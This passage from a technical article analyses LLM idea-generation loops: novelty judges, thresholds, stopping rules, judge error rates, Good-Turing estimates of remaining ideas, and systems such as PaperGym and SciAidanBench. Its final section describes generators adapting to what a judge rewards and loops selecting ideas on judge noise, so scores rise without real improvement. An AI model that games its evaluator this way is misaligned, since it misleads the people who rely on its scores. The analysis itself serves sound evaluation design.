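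However, an idea can become more novel than its first draft and still be routine. Revised ideas were longer, and many added the same fashionable parts, such as adaptive modelling, graph networks or several types of data. For the problem of finding the boundaries between units of speech, the first draft proposed a model that predicts pauses. The first revision combined acoustic and linguistic features and included the claim that it "differs from the existing research". The second added attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues describe such ideas as superficial recombinations of common concepts, with far less technical depth than real papers.

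The embedding check probably encouraged this, because extra terms can move an idea away from its neighbours without giving it a new mechanism. Ideas published in 2021 could also pass, because the reference set contained only papers from before 2021, while the test problems came from papers published in 2022.

### PaperGym: a loop with almost nothing to revise

PaperGym, the system in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, uses a judge model instead of a similarity threshold. GPT-5 reads up to 21 summaries of existing techniques, called seeds, and combines some of them into a method for a machine-learning problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searches the literature up to ten times and scores the method's novelty from 1 to 5. The process stops when a method scores at least 4, or after ten rounds.

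The loop ran on 30 problems under two conditions. When the system retrieved seeds from seven fields by their relevance to the problem, 28 of the 30 methods passed on the first draft. When it drew the seeds at random, 26 passed. The methods averaged 1.07 and 1.13 rounds respectively, so the other six all passed on their second draft.

The rubric explains why so few drafts needed revision:

| Score | What the method must be |
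|---|---|
| 1 | Identical to a published technique for the same problem |
| 2 | A surface variant of an existing technique |
| 3 | A combination of known mechanisms that someone has already used together |
| 4 | A combination that the search did not find used together, or a method with a named new component |
| 5 | A new mechanism with no close copy |

PaperGym's generator combines techniques by design. One of its methods, for training models on graphs and sensor data, combines ten elements from eight papers in five fields. The more parts a method has, the less likely a search is to find a paper containing all of them, so a method with enough parts scores 4 almost automatically. The other way to score a 4 is also easy, since language models readily invent names for components.

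As a result, at least 24 of the 30 first drafts in each condition scored exactly 4. A threshold of 4 accepts nearly all of them, and a threshold of 5 would send nearly all back for revision. Even methods that GPT-5 wrote without any seeds averaged 3.97.

No expert labelled the drafts, so we can't tell from these pass rates whether the drafts were good or the judge was lenient. One score suggests leniency. The method with ten borrowed elements scored 4, but the paper notes that researchers were already actively working on one of the method's main ingredients, continuous-time models for irregular data, and that the judge's search had missed this work.

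The same threshold can have the opposite effect with another rubric. Liu and colleagues tested the originality rating from ResearchAgent, another idea-generating system, and also required a score of 4 out of 5 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. That check rejected 98.5% of the ideas that researchers later published in part. The two sets of ideas were different, but the gap is large enough to show that a threshold's effect depends heavily on the rubric.

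Liu and colleagues also ran their own small revision loop, with 40 ideas and up to three rewrites. ClaimNov, their claim-by-claim check, rejected 3 of the 40 first drafts, and the Chain-of-Ideas check rejected 1. Both checks look for a paper that has already done substantially the same thing, so they pass most routine extensions of earlier work. A builder therefore needs to know the pass rate for first drafts to judge whether a loop improves anything. If 95% of first drafts pass, nearly all of the output is the generator's first attempts.

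### How many accepted ideas are novel

When the judge does reject drafts, the loop's results depend on three numbers. Let p be the share of drafts that are novel, g the share of novel drafts that the judge passes, and f the false-pass rate, which the builder estimates from a labelled sample. The chance that a draft is both novel and accepted is a = pg, and the chance that the judge accepts it at all is

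s = pg + (1 − p)f.

Suppose that 10% of drafts are novel, and that the judge passes 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Then a = 0.08 and s = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. If every draft is an independent attempt with these same chances, the probability that a run of up to N rounds ends in a novel idea is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula for a system that generates N candidates and picks one of the accepted ones at random. Stopping at the first accepted draft gives the same probability, because no position in the sequence is better than another. The first factor is the judge's precision, the share of accepted ideas that are novel, which here is 0.08/0.26, or 31%. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one idea within N rounds.

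| Round limit | Runs that accept an idea | Runs that accept a novel idea | Runs that accept an old idea | Novel share of accepted ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 8% | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 59% | 18% | 41% | 31% |
| 5 | 78% | 24% | 54% | 31% |
| 10 | 95% | 29% | 66% | 31% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 31% | 69% | 31% |

More rounds raise the acceptance rate but not the precision. With a limit of ten rounds, about 95% of runs end in an accepted idea, and more than two thirds of those ideas are old. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures what a judge adds by subtracting the generator's own accuracy from the judge's precision. Here the judge adds 31% − 10%, or 21 percentage points, however long the loop runs.

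Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how much is lost when an old idea passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) includes a loss for false passes in its analysis of generated code, where a program can pass its tests and still contain subtle bugs. In the example, each round brings an 8% chance of a novel idea and an 18% chance of accepting an old one. If a novel idea is worth v and acting on an old one loses l, the loop is worth running only when 0.08v is greater than 0.18l plus the cost of the model calls. It is therefore not worth running for a lab that loses more than about 44% of a novel idea's value each time it pursues an old one.

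### When drafts and errors depend on each other

Drafts in a revision loop are rarely independent, because each is a rewrite of the last. If the judge's feedback is useful, the simple calculation that assumes independence is too pessimistic. For example, if the judge's comments raise the share of novel drafts from 10% to 30% by the fifth round, and its error rates stay the same, 63% of the ideas that pass in that round are novel.

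Differences in difficulty between problems have the opposite effect, making repeated attempts succeed less often than the average success rate suggests. In Iyengar's mathematics example, a small Llama model solved problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Calculated from the measured rate for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

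Suppose that half of a builder's problems yield a novel draft 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 10%, and the judge is unchanged. Of the ideas that pass in the first round, 31% are novel. Problems that can yield a novel draft tend to pass sooner, so those that can't make up a growing share of later rounds. The share of novel ideas falls to 23% among those that first pass in round 5 and 14% among those that first pass in round 10.

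*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same pattern for mathematical reasoning: the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* observed it in code generation. A revision loop differs from both because its feedback may improve later drafts, and a builder needs labeled drafts from each round to tell which effect is stronger. Until then, it makes sense for an expert to review the ideas that passed in late rounds before the others.

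The judge's errors on successive versions of an idea can also depend on each other. Suppose the generator only rewords an old idea in every round. If the judge has an independent 20% chance of passing it each time, the idea passes within ten rounds 89% of the time. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same idea, however it is worded, only 20% of such ideas ever pass. Random errors are therefore especially harmful in a revision loop, because the judge has another chance to pass an old idea by mistake in every round.

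A builder can reduce random errors by requiring the judge to pass the same draft twice. If the judge's errors are independent, it would pass 64% of novel drafts and 4% of the others both times. Precision rises from 31% to 64%, but the share of runs that accept an idea within ten rounds falls from 95% to 65%. If the judge repeats its errors exactly, the second call changes nothing.

Real judges often repeat their errors. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote lowers precision when it raises the pass rate of bad answers by a larger factor than that of good ones, as it did on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. In the running example, suppose a vote raises the pass rate for novel drafts from 80% to 84% and for old ones from 20% to 25%. More of the novel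 drafts now pass, but precision falls from 31% to 27%.

### Plateau and fixed-round rules

A threshold rule stops when a draft reaches a set score, a plateau rule stops when drafts stop improving, and a fixed-round rule stops after a set number of rounds. Suppose six drafts for the hospital kitchen would score 3, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 7. A threshold of 7 stops at the fifth draft, with a score of 8. A plateau rule that requires a gain of at least one point stops at the third, with a score of 5. A fixed limit of six rounds returns the last draft, with a score of 7, unless the loop keeps the best one.

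*AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and rewrites proposals for telescope time, uses a more cautious plateau rule. It stops when two successive drafts have a cosine similarity above 0.90 and the score has changed by less than one point, or after three rounds. Requiring both conditions makes it less likely that a score repeated by chance will end the run. With a higher round limit, the same rule would let the kitchen's loop continue past the third draft if that draft's text differed enough from the second's. The rule in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* also waits until an answer has stopped both changing and improving. The paper notes that a language model's drafts are not guaranteed to converge, so a plateau rule also needs a round limit.

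A plateau in novelty scores means only that the generator has stopped making progress by the judge's measure. The drafts may have settled on an old idea with a score of 3. A loop can use a plateau to stop early and restart from a fresh draft, but it should count the run as a success only if the draft meets the threshold.

A flat score can also mean that the scorer has reached the limit of what it can measure. *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement* (Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in editing a protein to make it more stable. The researchers measured stability as ddG, where lower is better, and wanted proteins below −5, but their scorer had trained only on proteins with values between −4 and 10. The table compares the scorer's average score with the share of proteins that were below −5 according to FoldX, a separate program used as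 the reference.

| Round | Scorer's average | Proteins below −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.05 | 0.1% |
| 5 | −3.45 | 4% |
| 10 | −3.57 | 36% |

Between rounds 5 and 10, the score barely moved while the share of successful proteins rose ninefold. A plateau rule that required an average gain of 0.1 would have ended the run at round 6. A threshold of −5 would not have helped either, because the average score never came close to it. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore fixed the number of rounds at ten, past the point where the score flattened, and described a more principled stopping rule as an open problem. PaperGym's scores bunched at 4 for a different reason, but they would be an equally poor guide to when to stop.

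A fixed number of rounds worked for the protein because the edits kept improving it, but language models' rewrites are less dependable. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a model to improve its own answers and ran it for five rounds (*Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*). Every round's answers beat the originals on average, but more rounds did not reliably improve them. On summaries, the second round had the highest rating, 1049, and the fourth had the lowest of the five, 985. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that without a judge checking each revision, some later answers were worse than earlier ones. A loop with a fixed number of rounds should therefore save every draft and choose among them at the end.

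To choose the best draft, the judge only has to rank the drafts. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) tested this on advice for rice growers in Japan. The judges scored every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than experts did, so a threshold on the experts' scale would have been far too easy to meet. But the average of the judges' scores always peaked within one round of the experts' peak. The best single judge did so in 87.5% of cases, and the worst, which was the model that had written the advice, did so in 12.5%. This was one case study, and it did not concern novelty. Finding a peak also requires generating drafts past it, and the best of ten drafts may still not be novel.

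The choice of rule also depends on the cost of each round. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) treats refinement as a trade-off in which each round has a fixed cost c and may raise a score between 0 and 1. The simplest rule for this trade-off is to continue while the expected gain from one more round exceeds c. If a rewrite has a 30% chance of adding 0.2 to the score, and the loop keeps the old draft otherwise, the expected gain is 0.06. This calculation assumes that a higher score means a better idea. With a novelty judge, some of the expected gain may come from the generator adapting to the judge's scoring, without any improvement in the idea.

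### Setting the threshold from labelled ideas

A builder can choose a threshold by applying the acceptance formula to ideas that experts have labelled. Suppose experts label 200 of the kitchen's drafts and find that 20 are novel. The builder counts how many novel and non-novel drafts would pass at each threshold, then works out how runs of up to ten rounds would end.

| Threshold | Novel drafts passed (of 20) | Old drafts passed (of 180) | Novel share of accepted ideas | Runs ending in a novel idea | Runs ending in an old idea | Runs ending in none |
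|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 72 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 7 | 16 | 36 | 31% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| 8 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 25% | 8% | 66% |

The earlier calculation used a judge with a threshold of 7. Raising the threshold to 8 makes the judge miss more novel drafts, but more runs end in a novel idea because fewer stop early on an old one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes the same point about judges in general: when a system has many candidates to choose from, missing some good ones is acceptable as long as those that pass can be trusted. A larger budget of rounds therefore favours a stricter threshold. With 30 rounds, a threshold of 9 would end 53% of runs in a novel idea, nearly as many as the 55% for a threshold of 8, and the ideas it accepted would be more likely to be novel.

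The following relation shows how strict a judge has to be:

novel accepted ideas / old accepted ideas = (p / (1 − p)) × (g / f).

When one draft in ten is novel, the first factor is 1/9. For half of the accepted ideas to be novel, the judge must pass novel drafts at nine times the rate of drafts that aren't novel. A threshold of 7 gives a ratio of 4, and a threshold of 8 gives 12. A better generator also helps. If it produced three novel drafts in ten, a ratio of 4 would make 63% of accepted ideas novel.

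Precision estimates at the strictest thresholds are based on the fewest labels. At a threshold of 9, only eight labelled drafts pass, so the 95% confidence interval for the 75% precision is wide, from 41% to 93%. A builder needs more labels near the top of the scale before relying on that estimate.

Changing the threshold can make a seemingly useless check useful. Liu and colleagues tested ScholarEval, which scores an idea against related papers. With a threshold of zero, it caught none of the 380 disguised papers. With the threshold that worked best on the test data, it caught 359, but it also rejected 29.5% of the ideas that researchers later published in part. These last two results are somewhat optimistic because the threshold was chosen using the same data.

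Some scores have no good threshold. In a pilot for ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues tried rejecting every idea that scored below 0.5 for novelty or had a claim that a single earlier claim strongly covered. This rule caught none of 106 ideas that already existed. A cut-off of 0.6, without the second condition, caught 46% of them but also rejected 30% of the ideas it should have passed. Liu and colleagues then replaced the numerical threshold with a stronger model that read the evidence and decided. Scales that give most drafts the same score, such as PaperGym's, have a similar problem. The builder has to rewrite the rubric to separate those drafts before a threshold is useful.

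The labelled sample should include drafts from every round, weighted by how often the loop reaches that round. First drafts alone can't show whether the feedback makes ideas more novel or only makes old ideas harder for the judge to recognise. If the false-pass rate is 20% in the first round and 40% by the fifth, a threshold based on first drafts will be too low for most of the run.

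## Stopping when new ideas run out

*AidanBench* (McLaughlin, Uppuluri and Campbell, 2024) tests language models by having them keep listing answers to open-ended questions. A model scores higher the longer it goes without repeating itself or giving an incoherent answer. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* uses a scientific version, SciAidanBench, in which an embedding model and a judge both check each new answer for novelty, and the judge also rates its coherence from 0 to 100. The run ends at the first answer that scores below 0.15 for novelty or 15 for coherence. The score is the number of accepted answers, with no upper limit.

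AidanBench leaves out the judge's novelty check, and its rules have changed over time. In an early copy of the code on uithub, a run ended when novelty fell below 0.1 or coherence was 3 out of 10 or lower, and the score was the sum of the novelty scores. SourcePulse's *AidanBench* entry describes a later version that uses the same thresholds as SciAidanBench and counts answers instead. The two scores can rank models differently. Twelve answers with a novelty of 0.5 each and thirty with a novelty of 0.2 each both score 6 under the early version, but 12 and 30 when answers are counted.

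The early code could also end a run when no idea had failed. If a call to either model kept failing, or the judge's reply lacked a score in the expected format, the code stopped and kept the total so far. In the results, a network fault then looked the same as a generator that had run out of new ideas, so a loop should record why each run stopped.

### Results on older models

Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory chose the 155 questions in SciAidanBench, such as how to deliver gene-editing machinery into specific cell types. They ran 30 variants of 19 models, with o1-mini as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question without extended thinking and 31 to 35 with it. GPT-4o averaged about 10 and o3 about 25. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, including the judge, so the results are more useful for understanding the count than for predicting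 a current model's score.

The counts varied widely between questions, and more so for the stronger models. The paper presents this as evidence that strong models are creative in bursts, but stopping at the first failure produces a wide spread even when every question is equally hard. Each run contains one failure, so an average of 33 accepted answers means one answer in 34 failed. If every answer had that chance of failing, about one run in nine would end with three accepted answers or fewer, and one in ten would reach 77 or more. The spread would also grow with the average.

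Some questions are surely harder than others, but separating difficulty from luck takes several runs of each question. With this much luck, an average over 155 questions would have a standard error of about 2.7 ideas. The differences among the extended-thinking variants, which range from 31 to 35, may therefore be noise, but the jump from 18 is too large to be noise.

Extended thinking may raise the count without giving the model more ideas. The paper suggests that a model can use it to generate ideas and discard the repeats before answering. One of the paper's combined systems has a similar advantage. Five models each propose an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picks one, and only that one is checked, so four of the five candidates could be repeats without ending the run. This system beat every individual model, perhaps partly because the five models have different knowledge.

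When models took turns instead, a team of the five best models, with better ones chosen more often, beat every model working alone. But a team made up of the best model from each of five companies did worse than the strongest model alone. A likely reason is that one bad answer from the weakest member ends the run for the whole team.

### How judge errors change the count

Suppose that a generator has exactly 30 valid ideas and offers them one at a time. The judge wrongly rejects each with probability r, independently of the others. The k-th idea gets onto the list only if it and all the ideas before it pass, which has probability (1 − r)^k. The expected count is the sum of these probabilities:

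E = (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^30) / r.

With a false-reject rate of 2%, the expected count is about 22. At 5%, it falls to about 15, half of the ideas the generator could have produced. The table repeats the calculation for generators with more ideas.

| False-reject rate | 30 ideas available | 60 ideas available | 120 ideas available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 2% | 22 | 34 | 45 |
| 5% | 15 | 18 | 19 |
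| 10% | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When the judge's false-reject rate (r) is 5%, a generator with four times as many ideas gets a count only four higher. Even with an unlimited supply of ideas, the average count would be (1 − r)/r, or 19. A 5% false-reject rate would be very good for a revision loop, and a small labelling study can't distinguish it from 2%.

Each additional check increases the chance of wrongly rejecting an idea. If the embedding check, the judge's novelty check and the coherence check each wrongly reject 1% of ideas, nearly 3% fail at least one of them. If generation stops at the first rejection, the expected number of ideas accepted out of 30 valid ones is then 19, compared with 26 for a single check.

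The false-reject rate may also rise during a run, because each new idea is compared with more earlier ones. Suppose the judge wrongly sees a match in one comparison out of 1,000. The chance of a wrong rejection is then 0.1% for the second idea and 2.9% for the thirtieth. A generator that never repeated itself would average about 40 ideas before its first wrong rejection. With five wrong matches per 1,000 comparisons, the average would be about 18.

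A judge that misses repeats lets the run continue too long. Suppose 10% of a generator's answers are repeats. A perfect judge ends the run at the first repeat, after accepting an average of 9 ideas. A judge that misses half of the repeats accepts an average of 19 answers, of which about one is a repeat. The count more than doubles, although the generator hasn't changed. Once the generator has no new ideas left, every further answer accepted is a repeat, and a judge that misses 90% of repeats would accept an average of nine before ending the run.

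The count alone can't show whether runs end because the generator repeats itself or because the judge wrongly rejects new ideas. An average of 19 accepted ideas per run could come from a perfect judge and a generator that repeats itself 5% of the time, or from a generator that never repeats itself and a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of its ideas. One AidanBench question asks for a real number greater than π and less than 4. It has infinitely many correct answers, but sentences containing 3.5 and 3.6 probably have similar embeddings, so the length of a run on this question may depend mostly on the embedding model.

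These calculations assume that errors are independent and equally likely throughout. In practice, a judge may be reliable on one question and poor on another, and rewording its prompt may change its error rate. If it wrongly rejects 10% of ideas on half the questions and none on the rest, the overall rate is still 5%, but the average count from 30 ideas is 19 instead of 15.

To find out why runs are ending, a builder can have an expert check only the final answer of each run. Suppose that 20 runs for the hospital kitchen collect 300 ideas, and the expert finds that 12 of the 20 final answers were new, so the judge's mistakes ended most of the runs. If the accepted ideas were all new too, the judge rejected 12 of 312 new ideas, or 3.8%. The other 8 runs ended on real repeats, which is one repeat for every 39 new ideas. With a perfect judge, the average run would have collected about 39 ideas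 instead of 15, provided that repeats did not become more common as the list grew. They probably would, and the estimate is based on only eight repeats, so 39 is rough and probably too high.

### Waiting for a second failure

A simple remedy is to discard a failed answer and stop only after two failures in a row. The table shows the expected number of accepted ideas for a generator that has 30 ideas to offer, under the same assumptions. The last column is for a run with a fixed budget large enough for the generator to offer all 30.

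| False-reject rate | Stop at first failure | Stop after two in a row | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22.3 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| 5% | 14.9 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

At a rate of 5%, one extra attempt recovers nearly all the ideas that the first-failure rule lost.

However, the extra attempt has to produce a different answer. AidanBench's early code ran the generator at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly deterministic, and listed only accepted answers in the prompt. A retry would have sent the same prompt and probably returned the same answer. A builder can avoid this by adding the failed answer to the list of answers not to repeat, or by raising the temperature.

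Waiting longer also gives the judge more chances to accept a repeat. Suppose the generator has run out of new ideas and the judge misses half of all repeats. Stopping at the first rejection adds an average of one repeat to the list. Waiting for two rejections in a row adds an average of three, and waiting for three in a row adds seven. A builder should therefore measure how often the judge misses repeats before choosing a longer wait.

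Two repeats in a row don't prove that the ideas have run out. A generator that still gives a new idea 70% of the time will produce two consecutive repeats after about 14 answers on average, even with a perfect judge. Requiring three in a row raises the average to about 51 answers.

### Generating first and counting afterwards

A loop with a fixed budget generates a set number of answers and counts the distinct ones at the end. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench* works this way. By default, the generator answers each prompt ten times independently, and a classifier decides which answers are equivalent. With a fixed budget, a wrong rejection loses one idea rather than ending the run early. The builder can also change the threshold or the judge and recount the same answers. If the run had stopped early, there would be no later answers to recount.

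The drawbacks are that the loop may generate many repeats and that a small budget hides differences between generators. With ten answers per prompt, a model that can produce only ten distinct ideas can score the same as one that can produce a thousand.

Counting distinct ideas also requires a rule for grouping them, because a chain of similar ideas can connect two that are different. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, had people mark identical ideas in five collections of student proposals. In one collection, a chain of matches linked a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. Counting each chain as one idea would have merged the two, so Kornish and Ulrich required every idea in a group to match every other. A judge model's matches can form the same kind of chain, so they need the same grouping rule.

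### Estimating what remains

Repeats in a set of independent answers carry information about the ideas that haven't appeared yet. Suppose that the kitchen's generator answers the same prompt 200 times, each time in a fresh session without seeing its other answers. After grouping, the results are:

| Times an idea appeared | Number of ideas | Answers used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
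| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 200 |

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer will be new is f₁/n, where n is the number of answers and f₁ is the number of ideas that appeared exactly once. Here it is 80/200, or 40%. Each of those 80 ideas came from an answer that was new compared with the other 199, so the next answer should be new about 40% of the time.

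Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the Good-Turing estimator at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Good published it in 1953 in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (cited in *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator*). The estimator doesn't assume that all ideas are equally likely, which suits language models because they produce some ideas far more often than others. It does require independent draws from an unchanging source, as Skorski (2021) states in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*.

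A standard approximation to the estimate's standard error is √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of ideas that appeared twice. For the kitchen this is about 0.05, so the true chance is probably between 30% and 50%. The estimate is less trustworthy when it is near zero. If every idea in a sample of 200 answers appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, but the generator may still be able to produce rare ideas that the sample missed. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator of this chance is reliable for every possible distribution.

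A builder can stop the loop when a new idea costs more than it is worth. The expected cost of a new idea is the cost of one answer divided by the estimated chance that the answer is new. If each answer costs 10 cents to generate and check, a 40% chance means that the next new idea costs about 25 cents. When the chance falls to 5%, it costs about $2.

The same calculation can help a builder choose between prompts or models. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) estimates, before each request, how likely each source is to return something new. Its version of the formula counts only the items of interest that have appeared once, but still divides by all the draws. In the kitchen example, the builder would leave incoherent proposals out of the 80 but keep them in the 200.

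Estimating the total number of ideas is harder than estimating the chance that the next one is new. Three common formulas give different totals for the kitchen's 200 answers, where S is the 121 distinct ideas and T is the total:

| Method | Formula | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely ideas | Solve S = T(1 − e^(−n/T)) | 181 |
| Good-Turing coverage | S / (1 − f₁/n) | 202 |
| Chao's lower bound | S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) | 243 |

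Kornish and Ulrich use the first formula, which comes from the capture-recapture method in ecology. Biologists catch, mark and release fish, and the more often they catch a marked fish again, the smaller the population must be. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the second formula to language-model answers grouped by meaning, and notes that the formula is undefined when every answer is different. The first two totals are below Chao's lower bound because a few popular ideas account for many of the answers. If all 181 ideas were equally likely, hardly any would appear ten times in 200 answers.

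*Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses Chao's formula to help decide whether to keep cataloguing liturgical chants. The formula gives a lower bound on the total, which the paper uses to avoid exaggerating the value of further cataloguing. A lower bound is useful in a generation loop for the same reason, but a judge's errors can inflate the estimate so that it is no longer a lower bound. Suppose the judge misses 10 of the 25 matching pairs in the kitchen's sample. Each missed pair becomes two ideas that seem to have appeared once, so f₁ rises to 100 and f₂ falls to 15. The estimated chance that the next idea is new rises from 40% to 50%, while the estimated total rises from 243 to 440. The builder can therefore trust the estimated chance of a new idea much more than the estimated total.

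### What the estimates show about people's ideas

Kornish and Ulrich's collections contain 1,368 ideas from students who worked separately. One collection had 290 ideas for products that college students would buy for under $50. Of these, 271 were distinct when two ideas counted as identical only if 70% of the raters who saw both agreed. The formula for equally likely ideas then gave a total of about 2,100 possible distinct ideas, with a 95% interval of 1,333 to 3,333. Lowering the threshold to 50% reduced the number of distinct ideas in the collection to 252 and halved the estimated total to about 1,000.

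Broad themes run out much sooner than individual ideas. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the 290 ideas by shared need and by general category. This time they allowed for some ideas being more popular than others, which slightly raised the estimated number of distinct ideas.

| What counts as one item | Found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct idea | 271 | 2,334 | 12% |
| Shared need | 147 | 225 | 65% |
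| General category | 88 | 103 | 85% |

A loop that rejects only near-identical answers might continue for thousands of answers, while a loop that rejects anything in a known category would stop early on the same topic. The builder has to decide which kind of repetition matters before checking whether the ideas have run out.

The rare ideas also may not be worth a long search. In these collections, fellow students rated ideas that resembled few others no higher than the rest, and in several comparisons they rated them lower. This may be because popular needs attract both more proposals and better ratings. The ratings measured appeal, not novelty, so they don't show that rare ideas are less original.

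### When the generator has seen its earlier answers

Good-Turing fails on the output of an ordinary listing loop because the generator is prompted to avoid its earlier answers and the loop stops at the first repeat. Both keep repeats rare, so their rarity is weak evidence of how many ideas remain. Suppose that a run accepts 22 ideas and ends when the next answer repeats one of them. Of the 23 answers, 21 contain an idea that appeared only once, so the formula gives a 91% chance that the next answer will be new. It would give the same figure even if the generator had just used up its last idea.

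*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) applied Kornish and Ulrich's formula for equally likely ideas to product ideas from GPT-4. Each session generated about 1,200 ideas, with all the earlier ones kept in the prompt. The formula gave a total of about 3,700 ideas for a plain prompt and 4,700 for one that asked the model to work in steps. These totals don't have their usual meaning, because Kornish and Ulrich's method requires each idea to be independent of those before it, but the comparison between prompts may still be useful.

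Two other features of the study make the totals hard to interpret. Meincke and colleagues counted ideas as identical only when their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.8, which raises the totals. A gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion, for example, scored 0.74 and counted as different ideas. Some ideas were also much more likely than others, which lowers the totals. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from all the prompts in the study, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker appeared 30 times each.

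Asking for many ideas in one call creates a milder dependence, because each idea is generated with the earlier ones in context. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used Chao's formula to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had missed, and they note that fragments drawn in one batch are not fully independent. Small batches may do little harm when repeats are rare. Kornish and Ulrich's students each supplied about five ideas, and a simulation suggested that avoiding repeats within those five hardly changed the result. For a generator that produces some ideas far more often than others, requesting one idea per fresh session is safer.

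A builder who wants to keep the listing loop can run it twice in separate sessions and compare the lists. Each run's context can include its own earlier answers but not the other run's. If each list has 30 ideas and 12 appear on both, the usual capture-recapture estimate of the total is 30 × 30 / 12, or 75. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both lists tend to include the ideas the generator is most likely to produce. Meincke and colleagues found that the most common ideas often came early in a response.

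An estimate from any of these methods applies only to the model and prompt that produced the answers. Meincke and colleagues found little overlap between the first 50 ideas from different prompts. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared AI-generated product ideas with human ones and found that the AI's coverage of the human ideas was still growing steadily at 1,000 ideas, although some kinds of ideas remained harder to reach. If the chance that the next answer is new falls to 5%, a builder can try another prompt or model before giving up on the topic. Comparing 20 or 30 independent answers from the new source with the existing list is enough to show whether it produces new ideas more than 5% of the time.

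## Preventing the loop from fitting its own judge

The calculations for both kinds of loop used error rates measured on a random sample of ideas. But a loop outputs the ideas that the judge scored highest or passed, and the judge's mistakes are more common among those than in a random sample. Scores can therefore rise during a run while the ideas get no more novel. One cause is selection on noise, where the loop keeps an idea because the judge happened to overrate it. The other is adaptation, where the generator learns from feedback what the judge rewards and produces more of it.

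### Selection on noise

Suppose ten proposals for the hospital kitchen all deserve a 6 for novelty, but the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 7.5 on average. With 50 such proposals, it will be about 8.2. A builder who compared the two winners would think the larger pool had produced a better idea.

Most pools contain some real differences. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much of a winner's score is luck in that case. If true novelty has a standard deviation of s and the judge's errors have one of e, the top score is too high by an average of

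κe² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.54 for 10, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. With ten ideas and s = e = 1, the winner scores 2.2 points above the pool's average, and half of that lead is luck. If the generator's ideas are more alike, with s = 0.5, the lead is 1.7 points and 80% of it is luck. The winner is still better on average than an idea picked at random, so ranking is worth doing, but its score is inflated.

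Stopping at a threshold has a similar effect. A draft that deserves a 6 will pass a threshold of 7 about 16% of the time, and when it does, its average score is 7.5.

Hu and Tang measured this inflation in loops where a Qwen model rewrote its own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of test items. When that set had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. A novelty score based on one or two judge calls has the same weakness, although its noise comes from the judge's opinions rather than from a small test set.

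A judge whose scores correlate with human ratings overall can still be poor at picking the best answer. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used a judge to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given, partly because 67% of the comparisons were ties. In another test, with two answers per prompt, having the judge compare the answers directly instead of scoring them separately raised that share from 21% to 61%. The kitchen's proposals all answer one problem, so a builder should measure how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings among proposals for that problem.

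### Adaptation in essay revision

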